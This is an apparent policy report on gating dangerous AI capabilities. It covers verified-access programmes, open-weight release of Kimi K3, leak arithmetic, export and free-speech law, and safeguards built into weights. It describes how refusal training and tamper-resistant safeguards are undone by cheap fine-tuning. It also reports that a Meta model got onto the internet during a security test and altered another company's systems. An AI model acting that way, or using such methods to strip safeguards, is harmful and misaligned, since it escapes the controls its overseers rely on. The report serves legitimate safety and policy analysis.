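When the safeguards interfere with the engineer's work, the engineer applies for wider access. The provider checks an identity document, or asks the hospital to confirm the job and take responsibility for the account. Checking an institution takes less work, because one application can cover a whole team, but it favours people with employers. A student who finds software flaws in the evenings may be as skilled and honest as the engineer, but has nobody to vouch for them. A personal route, based on identity and a record of past work, would let in more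 of these researchers but require more checking.

The provider then relaxes particular safeguards. The engineer might get help finding and repairing flaws but not writing a working attack, and would have no reason to get wider access in biology. Permission could also expire, as a Swedish chemical licence does.

Monitoring continues after approval, since a criminal can steal a verified account and an honest employee can turn dishonest. If the engineer's account begins probing a bank's systems, the provider can suspend it and ask why. The provider can also report serious cases to the authorities, but a duty to report needs a clear definition of what to report, or a nervous company will report far too much.

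All this requires logs, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits is a real drawback with customers. European chemical sellers keep their records for much longer, but those records hold little more than a name, an amount and a purpose, while a month of conversations may include a company's source code or somebody's medical worries. A short retention period limits the damage from a leak, but it may also prevent investigators from seeing the early stages of a six-month plot. Providers could reduce the privacy risk by storing identity documents apart from conversations and letting staff connect the two only after a serious flag.

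### Who gets in

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply on behalf of a team, and researchers who need even fewer restrictions can ask for an invitation. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Anthropic's Glasswing works through institutions. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). These figures count issues found, not repaired, but they show why defenders wanted the model back. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the June shutdown had not improved safety at all. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Fable 5.1 to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic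 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

These figures count the people and organisations admitted, or what they found, but not how many applied, how many the companies refused or how long the rest waited. Refusal rates showed how unevenly European governments licensed explosives precursors, and AI companies could publish their own without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

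Governments have also begun to influence the lists. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

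Foreign users are the most exposed to this. According to Semafor, US officials had worried that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. European officials resented depending on decisions made in Washington. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics into national security. A hospital in Lyon needs secure software as much as one in Boston does, but a list of approved American institutions does not help it.

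The order also covered the laboratories' own foreign staff, but not citizens or permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, therefore overstate its effect when they argue that it locked most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad, but many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that some of those shut out may have been the people needed to fix the safeguards, which would matter even if the group was much smaller.

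### Users who leave for models without checks

Customers who dislike identity checks can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to use and advertised that no border could cut it off. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a market response to the order. But Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising of its release.

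They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Most of that period came before the order, and lower prices could explain much of the growth. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most. The figures show that substitutes exist and that many developers find them good enough, but not how many users Anthropic lost because of the order.

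Identity checks can drive users away, which is a reason to require them only for sensitive requests. A passport check for every chatbot user would put off people with nothing to hide, while a check for advanced hacking tools would affect a small group, many of whom already prove their identity to employers and clients.

Attackers can also switch to open-weight models. If these catch up with hosted models within a few months, as *Beyond the Binary* finds, verified access can keep a particular ability from attackers for only about that long. The delay may still help a good deal with software flaws, because defenders who get the stronger model first can use those months to find and permanently fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. It helps less with biological threats, because defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly.

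## Openly published weights: who could check the recipient

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, its most capable model, for anyone to download. Unlike the provider of a hosted model, Moonshot cannot check who uses the downloaded copies or block anyone from using them. Several other companies handle the weights before they reach a user and could make some checks, but none of them deals with every user.

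### From Moonshot to the user

Moonshot had the best opportunity to check who received K3's weights. For eleven days it offered the model only through its own platform, where it could log requests and close accounts. It could then have sent the weights only to recipients it had vetted. Instead, in its release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot invited everyone to download and run the model. The licence on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone copy, alter, redistribute or sell it without giving a name or a purpose.

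The licence's main conditions depend on revenue and user numbers. A company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a criminal group that runs K3 for its own purposes has no reason to contact Moonshot.

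Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to a chemical seller. It lets publishers require an account and approve each applicant before a download, and it can delete a page. But it would have little basis for refusing or reporting anyone, because everyone who wants K3 downloads the same 1.56 terabytes, whereas a chemical seller may notice an odd quantity or combination. A second page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese sharing site that US officials could not easily control.

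The files are easy to copy because they fit on a two-terabyte drive and download in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. *Kimi K3*, a Hugging Face page from the separate account DD54, reposts Moonshot's description and loading instructions, so deleting Moonshot's own page would not remove them. People also share altered versions of models. American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face that people built or modified from Alibaba's Qwen family. A site can find exact duplicates by comparing files, but it has no equally simple test for a fine-tuned model.

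K3's size gives the companies that host it a chance to check who uses it. Holding the weights alone takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run the model on their own equipment. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter. Each host has the same powers over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's, but a banned user can try another host.

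A company that only rents out computers knows who is paying, but usually not which model the customer runs. Users with their own hardware don't have to deal with anyone after the download.

| | Register the recipient | Refuse the recipient | Report suspicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, before publication | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it can see requests |
| Hugging Face | Yes, by requiring an account | Yes, until copies exist elsewhere | Hardly, since all downloads look alike |
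| Someone who holds a copy | Only by choice | Only by choice | Unlikely |
| Company selling access to K3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |
| Company renting out computers | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| User with enough hardware | No | No | No |

### One leaked file supplies everyone

A sack of fertiliser that goes missing from a farm supplies one bomb maker, who uses it up. Model weights can be copied repeatedly, so if one recipient leaks them, they can supply everyone who wants the model, including people who would have failed every check.

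This makes a gated download, which only approved people may take, much more fragile than a licence to buy chemicals. Suppose that each recipient has the same chance *p* of leaking the weights, whether by choice, through carelessness or because of a theft. A single recipient keeps them safe with probability 1 − p, and all N recipients do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Therefore:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

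If each recipient independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. The table also shows the results if better vetting halves each recipient's chance of leaking.

| Recipients | Leak chance at 0.1% each | Leak chance at 0.05% each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | about 10% | about 5% |
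| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |

If the recipients were buying fertiliser, the better vetting would halve the number of stolen sacks in every row. For weights, it nearly halves the overall risk with 100 recipients but barely reduces it with 10,000. To keep the overall risk below 10 per cent with 1,000 recipients, the developer would need to reduce each recipient's risk to about 0.01 per cent.

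The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so one recipient's leak doesn't affect the chance of another's. But recipients share software, cloud companies and sometimes staff. If all 1,000 kept the weights with the same cloud company, and a break-in there were the only danger, the chance of at least one leak would be 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Shared risks can therefore make the formula too pessimistic, provided the estimate for each recipient is right.

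Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights. If each of 100 recipients has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. If one of them instead has a 20 per cent chance, the total rises to about 28 per cent. A developer would therefore gain more from finding the one careless recipient than from making the other 99 slightly more careful. The word "recipient" can also mislead, since a university that gets one approved copy may give dozens of people access to it.

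The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each recipient has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights per year, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients is 5 per cent in six months and 39 per cent in five years. Gating is therefore better suited to holding a model back for a few months than to keeping it secret indefinitely.

Two gated releases failed in this way. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but people had already made copies. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. That copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark used to trace its origin. A watermark can help identify a leaker, which may make other recipients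 more careful, but it does not recover the leaked file.

Neither leak is known to have caused a disaster, and both models were weak by today's standards. The leaks show only that vetted recipients can leak weights, and two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. A developer that wants outside researchers to study a dangerous model can avoid this problem by letting them work on the developer's servers, so that they never hold a copy of the weights.

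### The law in late 2026

US export regulations generally don't cover published information, meaning information its owner has made available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. The short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025 applied this principle to model weights. It exempted open weights and controlled closed ones only if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time.

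Because of the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence or an exception to give powerful weights only to vetted foreign researchers, even if it forbade them to share the files, but could have given the same weights to the whole world without either. The department never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed model weights from the control list, which ended this incentive to publish openly. The general exemption for published information remains.

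The safety review that the Trump administration set up in the summer also exempts US open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The White House described the plan to the main US AI companies on 4 August. Xinhua reports that the plan asks developers to voluntarily submit closed US models for testing before release if the models show state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that officials might still review an open-weight model that made a leap in ability. The White House had still not published the plan in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

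During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this decision would exempt 1.2 from the US government's review, even though Meta could not withdraw the published weights if something went wrong. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms.

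The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation requirement but not the other two. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

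K3 probably falls into the stricter group. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, a word or part of a word. Moonshot gives K3 104 billion active parameters, so it would have reached the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the amount of training data as undisclosed, but Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion tokens for the much smaller Kimi K2 in 2025. K3's licence may also disqualify it from the exemption, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as open if some commercial users need a separate one. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a risky model from the European market, which could end access to a hosted model. An order to withdraw K3 would affect Moonshot and the larger hosts, but downloaded copies would keep working.

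China's government has encouraged open release. Its action plan for global AI governance, published in July 2025, calls for more international cooperation on open-source AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require some companies to register services they offer to the public in China, but they don't govern what a foreigner does with downloaded weights.

Chinese companies also publish weights for commercial reasons, which could change. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first model was closed and did poorly, and the company published the weights of later ones to attract users. Moonshot also lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3 and had to pause new sign-ups. Alibaba, by contrast, has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud.

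The US government has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou describes a US response that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying by distillation, and support for American competitors.

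### What cloud companies could check

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the time President Biden left office. The reporting duty would not have covered most misuse of K3, because Moonshot has already trained the model and running it takes far less computing power.

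The November 2026 rule on data-centre chips has a similar gap. The department's export-control bureau presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Nobody would therefore notice a small group of criminals renting 20 chips through a firm in Ohio.

K3's licence gives the government more opportunity to intervene, because companies that earn more than $20 million a year need a contract with Moonshot before they can sell access to the model. Nearly every large cloud company earns more than that. Interconnected points out that US law is better suited to blocking such a contract than a free download. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and sanctions can forbid Americans to do business with a named firm. Peter Harrell, a former Biden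 administration official, has suggested that a court might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information.

But blocking the contracts could backfire. The hosts are the only companies that can both see what K3's users ask for and close their accounts. If the government drove them out of the business, users with enough money would rent computers and run K3 themselves, and the rest would turn to hosts abroad. The government would do better to require hosts to keep records, report serious misuse and check customers who want help with hacking. That would also spare people who use K3 to draft letters.

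### Testing before the weights come out

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hosted version of K3 before its weights came out, even though US rules didn't require an official test. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the release.

The institutes first asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model at hacking. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the leading hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

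The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so this result applies at most to small, badly protected systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

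The leading US models were tested with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but it overstates the gap between those models and K3 for an anonymous attacker, who can use all of K3's ability but only as much of a hosted model's as its safeguards allow.

With a few days' notice, the institutes could warn defenders but had no power to delay the release. MacCarthy wants to require tests for both open and closed models and ban any model that fails. Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its guardrails. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safety features from a closed model, by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs.

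That answer understates the difference, since a hosted provider can notice such attempts and close the account. A better reply is that the tests should measure what a model can do with its guardrails off. Losing the guardrails matters little if a model intended for publication is harmless without them, but promises about guardrails should not reassure anyone if the model is dangerous without them.

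*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers instead of just deciding whether to publish. A developer might first host the model, then give a few vetted researchers access, and finally publish the weights. Moonshot's eleven days of hosting were a very short first tier. Publication should require the strongest evidence because it is the only step that nobody can reverse. The industry letter in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* supports open weights but acknowledges that they carry "real and distinct risks" and are outside the developer's control once released.

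Developers would have more reason to cooperate if the law offered them a safe harbour. A developer that tested its model properly, published the results and waited for an agreed period would not be liable for what strangers did with the weights afterwards. European explosives law already protects online marketplaces in much the same way if they have suitable procedures. Small developers would gain most, because a single lawsuit could ruin them. But developers would have no reason to do more than the safe harbour required, and it would mean little to a company such as Moonshot, which American courts can't easily reach.

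### Bans and export controls

MacCarthy's ban would apply to hosting sites and cloud companies. He concedes that it would not remove every copy, but argues that it would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. He compares this to laws on guns and copyright.

The copyright comparison is closer, because it also concerns files that people can copy at no cost. Copyright enforcement has taken a great deal of pirated material off respectable websites, and anyone determined to find a film can still do so. A ban on weights would probably work in the same way, which is a problem because the people it is meant to stop are the determined ones. Suppose a ban ended 90 per cent of a model's ordinary use and 30 per cent of its misuse:

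Targetedness Ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.33

On these invented figures, the ban would be worthwhile only if misuse did more than three times as much harm as ordinary use did good. That might be true of a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic, but it is very unlikely for K3. A ban that takes effect before publication looks much better on these figures, because there are no copies to find and ordinary users do not yet depend on the model.

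Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. The strongest candidates are the chips that train and run models, the weights before a developer publishes them, and the companies that sell access. The case for controlling downloads is much weaker. According to Just Security, such a control would force developers to check every recipient, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

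A national ban on open release would also send users to foreign models. A second article in Just Security argues that such a ban would probably not slow China's progress and would help Chinese models spread around the world. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones within the United States. Both are good arguments against restricting all American open models, but they are less persuasive against delaying the release of the few that are well ahead of every foreign open model in a dangerous skill, because users could not get that skill from a foreign model.

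### Licensing and free speech

Publishing model weights, unlike selling fertiliser, may be a form of speech. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free expression could therefore limit any system that requires developers to get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the First Amendment, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

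The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software online, and two researchers sued. In *Bernstein* (1999) a federal appeals court held that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger* (2000) another appeals court held that source code is protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

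A judge might treat weights differently from source code because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can understand an argument by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Supporters of protecting weights as speech can answer that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and that publishing scientific data is a familiar kind of expression.

Even code protected as speech can be regulated to some extent. In *Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government would probably rely on this reasoning to delay a model's release because of its measured ability to break into computers. Its case would be much weaker if it chose which models to delay by the opinions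 they express.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, suggests what the protections might look like. It requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and prove that the film is not protected speech. For weights, this would mean a short deadline for the test, published criteria and a prompt hearing before a judge. The unpublished White House plan would not meet the requirement for published criteria if it became compulsory. These protections would be useful even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because they would make it harder for officials to punish a developer they disliked.

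### What a few months' delay is worth

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

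GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November, almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so it was further behind than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

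The estimate covers only hacking and two open models, and AISI probably understated what those models could do because it didn't tune its set-up for them. The estimate is also based on how quickly open models matched closed models released up to February. In April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match them. K3's results in July suggest that matching them was taking longer, at least for writing exploits.

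The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who waits for an open model to catch up may therefore save money as well as avoid the safeguards.

How much the gap helps defenders depends on how fast they repair their systems. If they fix 15 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, this share is still vulnerable when an equally able open model arrives:

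| Delay | Share still vulnerable |
|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% |
| 7 months | 0.85⁷ ≈ 32% |
| 10 months | 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% |

The monthly rate is invented, but at any steady rate the first months of delay prevent more harm than later ones. Extending a four-month gap by three months therefore prevents more harm than extending a seven-month gap by the same amount. Defenders also gain nothing unless they have access to the hosted models and the staff to act on the results.

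The present gap exists mainly because the leading closed laboratories have more computing power and keep their weights to themselves, not because any government chose it. A rule on release could lengthen the gap only by delaying the most capable open model of the day, and a single developer that refused to wait could end that delay for everyone. Once K3 was available, holding back a weaker American model would not have helped defenders.

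Openness also has benefits, which AISI describes as real. Users get privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Safety researchers need weights for some of their work. The June order on Claude Fable 5, which cut off customers everywhere within hours, gave foreign governments a good reason to value a model that nobody can switch off.

Many of those governments already depend on open weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that most national AI models with a known origin are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. About three-fifths of the originals are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. CNAS had earlier reported that countries increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier.

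Briefly delaying the open release of the most dangerous models would do these countries little harm. Llama was well behind the best models by mid-2026, but it was still the one they used most. A permanent ban on open release would harm them far more, since few could afford to train a competitive model from scratch and the rest would have to rent one from a company that might have to cut them off. The case for a delay of several months is therefore fairly good when a model would be the first open one with a serious new hacking ability. It is weaker for biological weapons, since a model that made them much easier to build would still be dangerous when the delay ended.

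## Safeguards built into open weights

A developer could change a dangerous model before publishing it, as well as delaying its release, so that every downloaded copy is less useful to an attacker. Manufacturers changed fertiliser and cold tablets for the same reason, which slowed misuse but did not prevent it.

The same is true so far of safeguards in model weights. In published tests, the best safeguards leave a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject, with little loss of general ability. But someone who has suitable data and knows how to train a model can undo them for less than $100 in computing.

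### How a developer can change a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it on chosen examples to make it useful and well behaved. The developer can add safeguards at either stage.

Data filtering removes text about dangerous subjects from a model's training data. The developer picks a subject to exclude, builds a program that recognises writing about it, runs the program over the whole collection and trains the model on what remains. The model cannot output information it never learned, but the filter will miss some dangerous texts and remove some harmless ones.

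Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. The developer gives the model harmful requests, rewards answers that decline and penalises answers that comply, until the model also declines harmful requests it was not trained on. An attacker therefore has to change only the model's tendency to decline.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard hard to undo. In one version, the developer simulates an attack by training a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measures how quickly the safeguard fails, and adjusts the original so that the next attack progresses more slowly. Unlearning, a related method applied after pretraining, disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

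Refusals alone offer little protection once the weights are public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, in testing its own open-weight model, brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

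### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, is the best-known test of filtering. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how the training data was filtered.

The researchers wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology that is related to weapons but harmless enough for open research. Their filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. This two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

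The team measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard test just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

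The team then attacked the models by training them further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), or about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

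In absolute terms the protection is thin. The attack used only a tiny fraction of the text in the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the price of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the data may be the real obstacle, since the texts and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker might not need the test questions, and once someone has assembled the texts, others can copy them.

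The team also trained the models on false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard on models much weaker than the best of their day. In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish gpt-oss-120b, it faced the more urgent question of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests before an open release should cover both the original model and the changes a malicious party could feasibly make to it.

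Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had expert staff and more than a million dollars of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at risky biology, using a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's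 R1, a leading open model, with browsing.

The hacking version hardly improved. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which training on hacking challenges did little to fix. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

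The tests also cast doubt on whether mild filtering works. OpenAI had removed some hazardous texts from the pretraining data and cut several biology collections by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. A model can probably learn most of a subject from half of the texts about it. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which used a far stricter filter.

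A worst-case test shows what one team managed in the time it had, so a better attacker might get further. The result also applies only to the model tested. The best open models are now far more capable than gpt-oss, so their developers cannot rely on OpenAI's finding.

### Tamper resistance before and after 2026

Claims of tamper resistance have a poor record. Papers on new methods often report that a safeguard survived thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that when other teams attacked these safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use a dozen or more examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But some safeguards did much worse than their inventors had reported, and those that lasted longer usually damaged the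 model's general knowledge and fluency.

In 2024, a team published a method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups then found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. TAR's developers had tested it on the kinds of attack used in training, but attackers could choose others. The fertiliser that supposedly could not detonate failed for a similar reason when someone tested it realistically.

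The strongest results of 2026 come from work on pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a mixed text. The study used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

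The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knew, not how much work an attacker would need to teach it. Token filtering was about ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can be combined with refusal training. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which is evidence against some researchers' suspicion that a model must understand a subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

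Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step in reverse, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

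| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew. In the largest model, an attacker had to do 20 times as much work as with document filtering alone. General ability suffered little, though the models lost some knowledge of biology along with the medical knowledge. But two million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in the largest model's original training. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

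The table also shows how hard it is to compare studies. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. The gap is probably due in part to how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored when it could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can get better at that by picking up the style and vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The number of tokens or steps a safeguard survives is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker was trying to restore.

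Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

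The loss was well targeted, but further training on the missing kind of protein restored nearly all of the ability, for $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The attacker's task is easier here than with text, because viral protein sequences are in public scientific databases and nobody has to write or select them.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Their models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding an unlearning method prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

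OpenAI's tests suggest the same. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in the biology version of their model to removing refusals and to the web browser.

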